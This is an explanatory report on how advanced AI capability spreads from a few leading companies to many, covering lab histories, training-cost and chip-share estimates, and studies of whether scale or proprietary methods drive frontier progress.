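# The spread of advanced AI capacity beyond the leading companies

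## From one leading laboratory to many model makers

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software and working through proofs. In the mid-2010s, most people in the field regarded the London company DeepMind as the leading artificial intelligence laboratory. As of late 2026, three American companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) compete for first place, and dozens of others, many of them Chinese, build models that match the leaders' earlier scores within months. The leaders' profits depend on how many companies can build such models and how far these newcomers erode their lead, as does the reach of any safety rule that a government applies to a handful of firms.

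The frontier is the level of the best models available at a given date. Companies often use stronger models internally before releasing them, so the term "public frontier" is sometimes needed to exclude unreleased models.

### What it takes to build a leading model

A model contains a very large set of numbers, its weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by feeding examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes how developers first collect and clean the data, much of it text from the internet, and then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training is the main training run. It lasts weeks or months,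 occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

Later training, or post-training, turns the base model into something useful. Developers show it worked examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers, which makes the rewards easy to assign. Post-training needs less computing power than the main run and more human labour. At this stage a company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 a growing part of the progress in AI has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

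The size of a training run has a simple measure: the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. This is the training compute, and the unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

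Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a real run achieves. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. Their estimates use a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, which peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 11 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 10,000 chips, and costs some $22 million.

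That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that, according to Bengio and colleagues, it now costs to develop a leading system from scratch. Some leading runs are larger than the one in the example, but much of the money goes on experiments. Before the final training run for a named model, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 per cent of this went on final runs, including post-training. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, the corresponding estimates are 22.6 per cent (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai).

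The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Excluding MiniMax's video models, the share of its computing used for final runs drops to about 12 per cent. The figures still suggest why a latecomer might get by on less. If 90 per cent of spending goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should be able to avoid some of that spending, and would then use a larger share of its computing for final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not.

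Companies must also pay salaries and buy the computing power to serve their customers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies. The figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of the company's own projections, and those for the Chinese companies on their listing documents.

| | Anthropic (all of 2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Z.ai (January–June 2025) |
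|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | (under staff) | 27% | 15% |

Even allowing for the different periods, Anthropic spent several times more on serving its customers than either Chinese company spent in total. At all three companies, computing for research and training was the largest expense.

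A model's maker decides who may have its weights. The maker of a closed model keeps them, and customers use the model through the company's service or through licensed partners. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since most companies that publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves. Bengio and colleagues stress that the maker cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can strip out its safeguards far more easily than those of a closed one. Open weights also help the technology spread, because a firm that could never pay for its own training run can start from someone else's finished model.

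### DeepMind, and a rival founded to stop it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying the company but declined to disclose the price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* gives a higher figure, worth well over $600 million at the time.

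The purchase put a very ambitious research group inside one of the richest companies in the world, which alarmed some people in Silicon Valley. On May 25, 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would use AI to empower individuals, which he called the "distributed version of the future". OpenAI, a non-profit, announced its plans in December 2015.

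These emails became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its founding purpose. Musk testified that OpenAI existed because Google's Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The jury did not have to weigh that account, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The emails are better evidence of what the founders were thinking, because they wrote them at the time and for each other. They agree with the testimony on the main point, that the founders did not want Google to develop advanced AI alone.

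At first, OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and he proposed raising all their salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

By 2017 the worry had shifted to chips. In emails from that summer, published by OpenAI (2024), its co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained why. In earlier years, having many chips let a company run many experiments side by side, which was no great advantage, and a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of chips on a single experiment. Sutskever estimated that the minimum number of chips needed to compete grew ten- to a hundredfold. He also estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI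 groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, while OpenAI had 600 in total.

These are a competitor's guesses. If they are even roughly right, DeepMind had the famous results but most of the hardware was elsewhere in the same company, so DeepMind was less of a lone leader than is usually thought. Other evidence from the time also points to Google as a whole as the leader. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, sent Musk someone else's tally of the papers submitted to a leading conference, with 83 from Google and 20 to 30 from each of the top American universities. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure.

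OpenAI's leaders concluded that they needed far more money than donors would give, and fell out over who should control a company that could raise it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the company and be its chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Musk feared that Hassabis might set up such a dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but told Musk that the structure he wanted would let him set one up too.

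Musk left the board in February 2018, convinced that OpenAI could not catch up with Google. Karpathy had written to him that anyone can re-implement a published idea almost at once, so a small laboratory that publishes its research may mostly be helping the rival with more chips. That December, Musk put the probability that OpenAI would matter compared with Google at zero, "not 1%", unless it found billions of dollars a year. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and began seeking that money.

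In 2017, Sutskever guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. He was wrong about what that money would achieve, but closer to right about the scale of spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### From GPT-3 to the Chinese start-ups

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could take on a new task given a few examples in the user's request. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. GPT-3 was still useful to other companies because it showed that a much larger version of a known design could do things the smaller versions could not.

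The next serious competitor was Anthropic, founded in 2021 by a group of former OpenAI researchers and managers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. They took no model with them, but they had experience building one.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and brought language models to the general public. DeepMind had never treated such models as the only way to reach AGI. ChatGPT left the company "blindsided", according to the publisher's summary of *The infinity machine*, a history of DeepMind (Mallaby, 2026). Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023, and Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April.

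Chinese companies entered the field over the same years. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. MiniMax followed in 2021, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in 2023. Alibaba, a large internet company, developed its Qwen models during the same period. Several of these companies publish their models' weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier, on several tests.

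Over the decade, a head start in staff, chips and reputation did not keep others out, but this history does not prove that leads in AI are always temporary. OpenAI overtook DeepMind with a different strategy. It bet on language models while DeepMind spread its efforts more widely, and it could pay for the bet only after it had given up being a pure non-profit. Google is still among the top three companies.

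### Who counts as a capable company

In this report, a capable company is one that has trained its own general-purpose model to within a stated distance of the frontier. Adapting a downloaded open-weight model does not count, however good the result. The first mover is the first company to reach a given level of capability, and a follower is one that reaches that level later. A company can be both at different levels. DeepMind, for example, was the first mover in Go and a follower in chatbots. The lag is the time from when the first model reaches a score to when a follower's model matches it. For o1 and R1, it was about four months on the tests where they were comparable.

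Under this definition, the same set of results can give different numbers of capable companies, depending on the stated distance. Suppose that company A reaches some score in January, B in March, C in July and D in December of the same year, and E the following autumn. Two companies count as capable if the distance is three months, three if it is six months, four if it is a year, and all five if it is two years.

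Real counts also depend on how far behind the best model a maker can be and still be included. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that new frontier abilities become widely available in under a year, but the two sources are not independent, because Bengio and colleagues take their comparison from Epoch AI's data. A limit of twelve months therefore includes the makers of the best open-weight models, while a limit of two or three months would probably exclude most of them. The right limit depends on the purpose of the count. A year's delay may make no difference to a government worried about misuse of a certain ability, but it may matter a great deal to a company that sells the best model on the market.

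People who accept all of this still disagree about what will happen next. Some think only a few companies can keep building the most advanced models, because each generation costs more than the last and hardly anyone can raise the money. Others expect advanced capabilities to spread to many companies, because ideas get out and the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling. Still others think a lead of a few months at the right moment could become permanent, because the leading company might use its models to speed up its own research.

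## The view that only a few companies can stay at the front

Some products cost a great deal to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. The company with the most customers then has the lowest cost per customer, so economists expect few competitors to survive. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applied this reasoning to AI, and its argument is still the basis of the view that only a few companies can stay at the frontier. Researchers can now check parts of that argument against newer estimates of training costs, chip stocks and the effect of computing power on test scores.

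### Large fixed costs

Training a model is a fixed cost. The developer pays for chips, data, staff and energy before the first customer arrives, and pays the same however many customers follow. Adapting the model to one customer's needs costs far less, partly because the customer usually supplies the data, and a single answer costs very little. If F is the fixed cost for a year, q the number of customers and c the cost of serving each of them, then

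average cost per customer = F ÷ q + c

Suppose that the fixed cost F is $2 billion and the cost per customer c is $40. A company with 10 million customers spends $240 on each, and a company with 100 million spends $60. At a price of $100, the larger company earns $4 billion a year, while the smaller one loses $140 on every customer. The larger company can put its profit into a bigger training run, so next year's newcomer has to match a better model and find customers at the same time.

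A company can also sell a general-purpose model in many markets at once, so each new use spreads the fixed cost further. Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one company could supply it more cheaply than two or more. They thought a handful of companies might survive in practice.

Vipra and Korinek also described other obstacles for newcomers. Few people know how to build a frontier model, and most of them already work for the leaders, so a newcomer has to pay them more to move. Large technology companies hold private data that others cannot get. By 2023 the leaders had also become more secretive. OpenAI, for example, did not publish the size or design of GPT-4. Network effects, where a product improves because more people use it, mattered less in Vipra and Korinek's view. Developers can train on their users' conversations,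 but this is a minor advantage, they argued, compared with the savings from size.

The argument applies only to the frontier. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek judged that computing costs were not high enough to keep newcomers from matching existing models for long. They saw the cost of future, larger models as the real barrier, and they expected intense competition behind the leaders. Many companies should be expected to match last year's models when a fixed level of performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year, as Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*. This is compatible with the view, which fails only if followers reach the frontier itself.

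So far, the membership of the leading group fits this view. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the makers of the most capable models, with Meta investing heavily to catch up. More than three years later, the same three companies contest first place, even though investors have poured money into their rivals. The leaders' customers now pay for much of the next round of training. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as those two, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. However, no company has gained a monopoly, and the three leaders have stayed close together for years and changed places.

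One reason may be that serving customers costs more than the theory assumes. In 2025, Anthropic's computing bill for serving customers was two-thirds as large as its bill for research and training. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between the two that year. If c in the example is $200 instead of $40, the smaller company spends $400 per customer and the larger one $220, so the smaller company's costs are less than twice as high instead of four times as high. But high serving costs also mean that a small company with a good model still needs a large stock of chips to win many customers.

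### The price of a leading run

The best-known estimate of how fast the fixed cost grows comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Companies can reuse the chips they buy after a training run, so the paper counts only the value the chips lost during each run, plus the electricity. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, and the paper assumes that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year.

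On this basis the cost of leading runs grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, the most expensive model in the study, cost $40 million. Rental prices for the same chips gave costs about twice as high and nearly the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues then extended the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027:

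$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

They concluded that only the best-funded organisations would then be able to pay for a frontier model.

The public record for 2026 is a little behind that forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the most expensive known training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. That is growth of about 2.0 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million would have grown to about $2.6 billion by July 2026.

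Missing data probably explain much of the gap. Companies have published little about their largest runs since early 2025, so the most expensive run may have cost far more than the most expensive one we know of. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Renting the chips would have cost $1.1 billion at the earlier worked example's rate of $22 million for every 10^25 operations. Cottier and colleagues found that owning the chips costs about half as much as renting them, which brings the estimate to about $550 million. A frontier run in 2026 therefore costs at least several hundred million dollars, and the leaders may already have spent more than a billion on one without disclosing it.

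A billion dollars would not be enough to compete with the leading AI companies. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the training run. Costs have risen as data centres have grown. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use, requires $38 billion up front. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

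Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing power of its final training run. That now looks low for a leading company, since Denain and Wu found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The comparison is loose, because the budget also paid for basic research and work on later models.

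Total spending by the leading companies has grown faster than the estimated price of a training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Established companies also get cheaper chips than most newcomers can, because a supplier will sign a long contract only with a customer it expects to survive. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic blamed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that these contracts cost "significantly more" than the company's multi-year deals.

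The same contracts could also make a leader fall behind. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with such obligations needs its sales to keep growing quickly. If that growth stops, the company could lose its lead sooner than any competitor could overtake it.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

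Counting chips is a more direct way to see who can train the largest models. Epoch AI measures a company's stock in H100-equivalents, which are the number of chips multiplied by their top speed relative to Nvidia's H100. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Companies seldom say exactly how many chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers most of the totals from electrical capacity and spending.

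By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Because installation takes time, perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the computing power in operation, and that the five developers with the most used less than half. In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates for each of the five.

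| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the world total if 16 million were running and 51 per cent if 12 million were. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

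These shares are too small to shut anyone out. The rest of the world's AI chips are used to run smaller developers' models, make pictures and video, and select what people see on social media. The argument for concentration depends on how the shares are changing. OpenAI reported that the electrical capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because newer chips do more work with the same power, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

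In its May article, Epoch AI worked out what would happen if this went on. Suppose that the two leaders start with 20 per cent, quadruple their computing power every year, and the world total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share is 27 per cent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five, doubling about every two and a half years.

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and small changes in the growth rates change the result a lot. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate while the leaders' stock still quadrupled each year, the leaders' share would double from 20 to 40 per cent in 18 months and pass 80 per cent in three years. If both stocks tripled each year, the leaders' share would stay at 20 per cent.

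The trend also cannot last, because once the leaders hold most of the chip supply, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Even if the illustration came true, the others would have plenty of chips by today's standards. After five years of tripling, the world's stock would be 243 times as large, and the others' 16 per cent would be about 38 times the world's entire starting stock. That would be enough to build any model that exists now many times over. Concentration of this kind could keep followers from reaching the front while doing little to stop them from matching what the leaders could do earlier.

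OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta already compete with their own frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon have the hardware to do so on a larger scale if they decide it is more profitable than renting chips to others.

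### What more computing power buys

All this matters less if the leaders owe their position to something other than chips. In the most detailed study of this question so far, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from the computing power used to train it, and how much from methods that its maker keeps secret.

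They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and subtracted the points a model would get by guessing. They estimated training compute by multiplying a model's parameter count by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six.

A test score cannot rise above 100 per cent, so more computing power cannot keep adding the same number of points. The authors therefore converted each score into log-odds, a scale without an upper limit. A score of 60 per cent means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. They then fitted this equation to the data:

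log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The training compute term measures scaling. The period effect covers improvements that reach the whole field, such as better training methods that everyone adopts. The developer effect is the "secret sauce", the extra performance that one company regularly gets from the same computing power in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains, including luck and choices made for only one model.

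Multiplying training compute by ten adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score. A model that scores 60 per cent would rise to about 77 per cent with ten times the compute, and to about 88 per cent with another tenfold increase. The second step uses ten times as much compute as the first but gains 11 points instead of 17.

The authors use the same number, 0.79, to express the other effects as amounts of computing power. The period effect for models from late 2024 and early 2025 is 0.69, and raising 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 gives about 7.5. Methods that spread through the field had therefore helped about as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have.

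To see what drives progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first year of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30 to 85 per cent, and training compute rose about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 |
| Period effect | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
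| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Scaling accounts for more than the whole gain. GPT-4.5 had no special efficiency to offset its cost, and it did worse than one would expect from an OpenAI model of its size. By the paper's calculation, training compute explains 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's. The paper summarises this as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier.

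Across all 809 models, however, training compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in performance, and nearly half comes from the model effect. Below the frontier, know-how matters a great deal. Small developers would need about 61 times as much computing power to match what the most efficient developers get from theirs. Even within one company, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range can need 41 times as much computing power as one near the top to perform equally well. Among the major developers, the computing power needed for a score of about 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period, with shared and private improvements contributing about equally. Including smaller developers, the fall was about 8,000-fold.

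The frontier result both supports and weakens the view that only a few companies can lead. It implies that clever methods alone will not put a company in front, which is a serious obstacle for Chinese developers, who face American limits on chip exports and have to rely more on efficiency and distillation. But it also implies that the leaders have few secrets that a competitor could not make up for by spending more. The number of companies at the front would then depend on how many can pay for the chips, and that number can grow whenever a rich company decides to try.

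The evidence that the leaders lack secrets is weak, though. The estimated developer effects for OpenAI and Anthropic are positive but very imprecise, because both companies have few models in the data and publish little about them. For OpenAI, the central estimate is equivalent to a tenfold saving in computing power, with a margin of error from no saving to a several-hundredfold one. The study's results are much more informative about Microsoft and Nvidia, which trained small, efficient models in these years, than about the leading companies.

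The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful too. OpenAI never published its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues took an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, scaling would have added 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that website, and scaling again made the largest contribution. However, the components in the second analysis do not add up to the printed total, which makes this check less reassuring.

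A bigger problem is the study's age. Its data end in March 2025, and the authors left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they could not measure the computing power this takes. When they added the ten they had excluded, scaling explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, but two tests cannot represent everything that models now do.

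Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. The new method did not stay in one company for long, as DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months. Reasoning also uses more computing power for every answer, so it may have shifted the advantage of companies with many chips from training models to running them.

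Comparing the companies also gives mixed evidence. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, and it now competes with OpenAI for first place. Meta had more than four-fifths as much computing power as Anthropic but does not compete for first place. A company apparently needs roughly a million H100-equivalents to lead, but that much computing power is not enough by itself.

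### Leaving the race, and renting out the chips

If the costs are as prohibitive as they look, we would expect some companies to have given up. Inflection AI is the clearest example. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek listed it among the leading developers of language models, with Microsoft and Nvidia as investors. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. Inflection then stopped competing at the frontier.

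xAI looked like another such case in May 2026. Musk's company had built Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, in 2024, and for a while it was the largest in the world. SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026. On May 6 the company, under its new name, announced in SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic would get access to Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year and was instead growing at a rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, its chief executive Dario Amodei said. Customers had run into usage limits. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil", as Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

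Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, for computing capacity at Colossus 1 and part of a newer site, Colossus 2, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. If the payment covered Colossus 1 alone, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for ordinary rentals. The real price is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but the quoted passage does not give the size of that part.

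The deal shows how a lead in sales can turn into a lead in chips. Anthropic had customers waiting, so an extra chip was worth more to it than to xAI, and it could offer a price that made it attractive for xAI to rent out half its chips. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 to answer its subscribers' requests. That frees other chips for research, even if Anthropic never trains a model there.

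xAI did not leave the race, however. SpaceX wrote in the same prospectus that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. By November, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and was the largest known AI data centre. SpaceX has since rented computing power to Google as well. It can use the income to build more, and it can take back its chips if it decides that its own models need them. For now, it is a developer that also earns money from two of the three companies it is trying to catch.

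Meta's Llama models were among the best available to download in 2023, but the company then lost ground to the leaders and to Chinese developers. It created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 to catch up, and Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited top researchers with enormous pay packages. Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. It used much of this to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks, and it could move some to the new laboratory. Inflection had no such business to support it. Meta is now building a data centre called Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the current capacity of Colossus 2.

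## The view that the ability spreads to many companies

Cheaper chips and better methods may soon let many companies afford a training run as good as the largest one, even if only a few can pay for the largest itself. Cautious supporters of this view expect that many companies will be able to build what the leaders built a year or two earlier. Bolder supporters expect the leaders' advantage to shrink until it hardly matters.

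### A warning from inside Google

In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI would win the AI race. He expected both to lose to open source, meaning the researchers and hobbyists who share models and code freely. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note saying they disagreed. The term "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett, who compares a lasting competitive advantage to the water around a castle, as Daniel (2023) explains in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*.

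Sernau's evidence came from the six weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked on March 3. By March 12 a programmer had the model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. A day later, anyone with one good graphics card could adapt it to a new purpose within hours using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. These can take up several thousand times less space than a full update. University groups soon had their own chatbots. One, Koala, cost $100 to train, and in more than half of comparisons people either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference.

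Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that developers would make more progress by working quickly on small models than slowly on giant ones. He also thought secrecy was pointless because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking their knowledge with them.

The first two predictions have failed so far. Customers now pay OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars a month to use closed models, and Mertens and colleagues found that progress at the frontier has come mainly from larger training runs. Sernau also left out the largest cost. Most of the cheap chatbots were adaptations of LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train, so making one did not give a hobbyist the abilities of a capable company. One of these chatbots, Vicuna, also learned from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so its makers benefited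 from OpenAI's spending too.

His point about secrecy has aged better, given how quickly reasoning models spread beyond OpenAI.

### Cheaper training helps the leader too

In 2017, training a program to correctly classify 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who gains when costs fall like this.

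A company invests i dollars in training compute. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, a relationship they write as f_h. The quality of the algorithms determines how much performance the company gets from those operations, which they write as f_a. Performance p is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call the two steps together compute efficiency. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

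A cheaper chip or a better algorithm that everyone can use always has two effects. It lowers the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, so more companies can afford to reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Every company, including the one already ahead, also gets better performance from the same investment, which they call the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors but give no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Company A can spend $1 billion on a training run, B $100 million and C $10 million. Their budgets stay fixed, and all three have access to the same chips and methods. Compute efficiency rises tenfold at each step. At the start, a model with a useful capability X would cost $10 billion, and one with a more advanced capability Y would cost $100 billion.

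| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of X | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| Companies that can build X | none | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| Cost of Y | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Companies that can build Y | none | none | A | A, B |

By step 3, all three companies have capability X. But A had X first, and it already had Y when B got X. When C builds X, A can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start. A always has ten times as much computing power as B, because each improvement multiplies both companies' computing power by the same factor.

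In this simple case the time lag between two companies depends on only two numbers:

lag in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute efficiency)

If compute efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.7 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.4 years behind. These lags would be shorter with faster efficiency growth, but they would not disappear.

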